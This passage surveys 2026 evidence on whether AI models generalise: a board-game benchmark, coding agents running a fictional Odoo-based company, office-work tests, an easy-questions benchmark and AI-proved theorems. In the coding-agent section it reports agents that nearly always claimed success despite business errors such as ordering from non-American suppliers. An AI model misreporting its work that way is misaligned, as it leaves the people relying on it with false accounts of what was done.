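Epoch AI later built a benchmark that comes close to this, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model gets the rulebook and plays the opening part of the game ten times. It can take notes, and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts. There are 21 objectives, and an experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough.

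Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, as of July 1, 2026, models didn't improve as they played. After a year of rising benchmark scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher, and their learning had not visibly improved. In the game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. Opus 4.8 also tried far fewer decks than Opus 4.1 had, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score.

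Epoch AI compares each model's score in the game with the score its general index predicts. GPT-6 Astra departed far from the general trend. Its index was only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its game score was much higher, and it achieved every objective on over half its attempts. It did this with one overpowered card that lets a player avoid much of the game. Earlier models had used the card without discovering all it could do. The best human tester had also relied on it, so this was legitimate play, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick.

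Models then began to learn from practice as well. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten playthroughs.

In July, Epoch AI interpreted the flat scores as evidence that models remain fairly limited by their training data. The cause of the later gains is unclear. A general improvement may have raised scores on an obscure game that no one was targeting, as in the deep world. Developers may equally have trained their models to keep better notes over long tasks, which would help with this game and many others.

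### Coding agents in an office

Coding is the most commercially important case of possible transfer because so much office work takes place in software. An agent that can write and run programs can in principle operate any of it. Some evidence also suggests that training on code helps with other reasoning. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, cite an experiment in which adding code to the pretraining data gave a relative improvement of up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning.

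Their own study, from April 2026, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company that ran on Odoo, a real system for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agents could write and run scripts but had very little documentation. In one task, two customers wanted 40 and 30 ergonomic chairs, with different deadlines and budgets. The agent had to allocate the stock and order the manufacturing while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%.

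On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. This is successful transfer, since the agent had to discover how the system worked by querying it. Performance fell sharply on tasks with five or more interacting decisions and constraints.

Some of the failures had little to do with programming. One policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent had access to suppliers' addresses, but its program searched their names for words like "American" or "Northern". In another task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It decided that such boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge that did not exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

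The agents nearly always reported success, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to the feedback the agents received. The computer returns an error message when a program contains a mistake, but not when a valid program orders from the wrong country. An agent that has learned to treat a program running without errors as a sign of success will therefore miss mistakes in the business itself. The skill of operating software carried over, but so did this habit, which works much better in programming than elsewhere.

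This tests more than transfer. The hardest tasks were difficult for people too, at least without a computer, and the study had no programming tasks with equally many constraints, which the agents might also have failed. Both models also date from 2025.

Newer models still fall short on office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports October tests of models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index, met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

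### Famous proofs and easy questions

In late 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but the best models still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the mathematical results. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a proof, which the proof checker Lean can verify, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

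Their benchmark, published on November 24, contains 544 short questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark tests known weak spots and isn't a fair sample of easy questions.

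The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The top models also solved every group at least once when they had several tries, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it reliably.

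A mathematical proof is subject to the opposite standard, because only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A proof checker can pick out a system's successful attempt and discard the failures, so only the best attempt counts. The same system would do very badly if it had to be right every time. The exam penalises a model's worst attempt, so its results don't contradict the proofs.

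The mistakes were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. This favours several abilities over one, because a model with a single ability strong enough for the Riemann hypothesis would not obviously fail at tasks involving coffee mugs. But a brilliant mathematician with poor eyesight could show the same pattern and still have a general ability to learn.

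The proofs are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. No training text contained them, and a problem that experts had failed to solve for over a century must require at least one step that is hard to find. In Chollet's terms, the generalisation difficulty was very high.

The systems also had an enormous amount of mathematical experience to draw on. Mathematics has centuries of textbooks, papers and solved problems, and developers can generate exercises and check the answers automatically. The systems already knew the definitions, the standard methods and what counts as a proof, so their new results show depth in a field whose foundations they had learned thoroughly. Proving a new theorem in number theory doesn't test whether a system could learn the foundations of an unfamiliar field from a small amount of material, as it would have to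 do to learn Kalamang from a grammar book.

Dense coverage of a field in the training data isn't enough for discoveries either. Models have read a great deal about machine learning and write its code well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking agents in October to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. They may have done so much worse here than in mathematics because testing an idea in machine learning takes a slow and costly experiment, whereas a computer can check a finished formal proof cheaply. One comparison with one paper can't establish that this is the reason.
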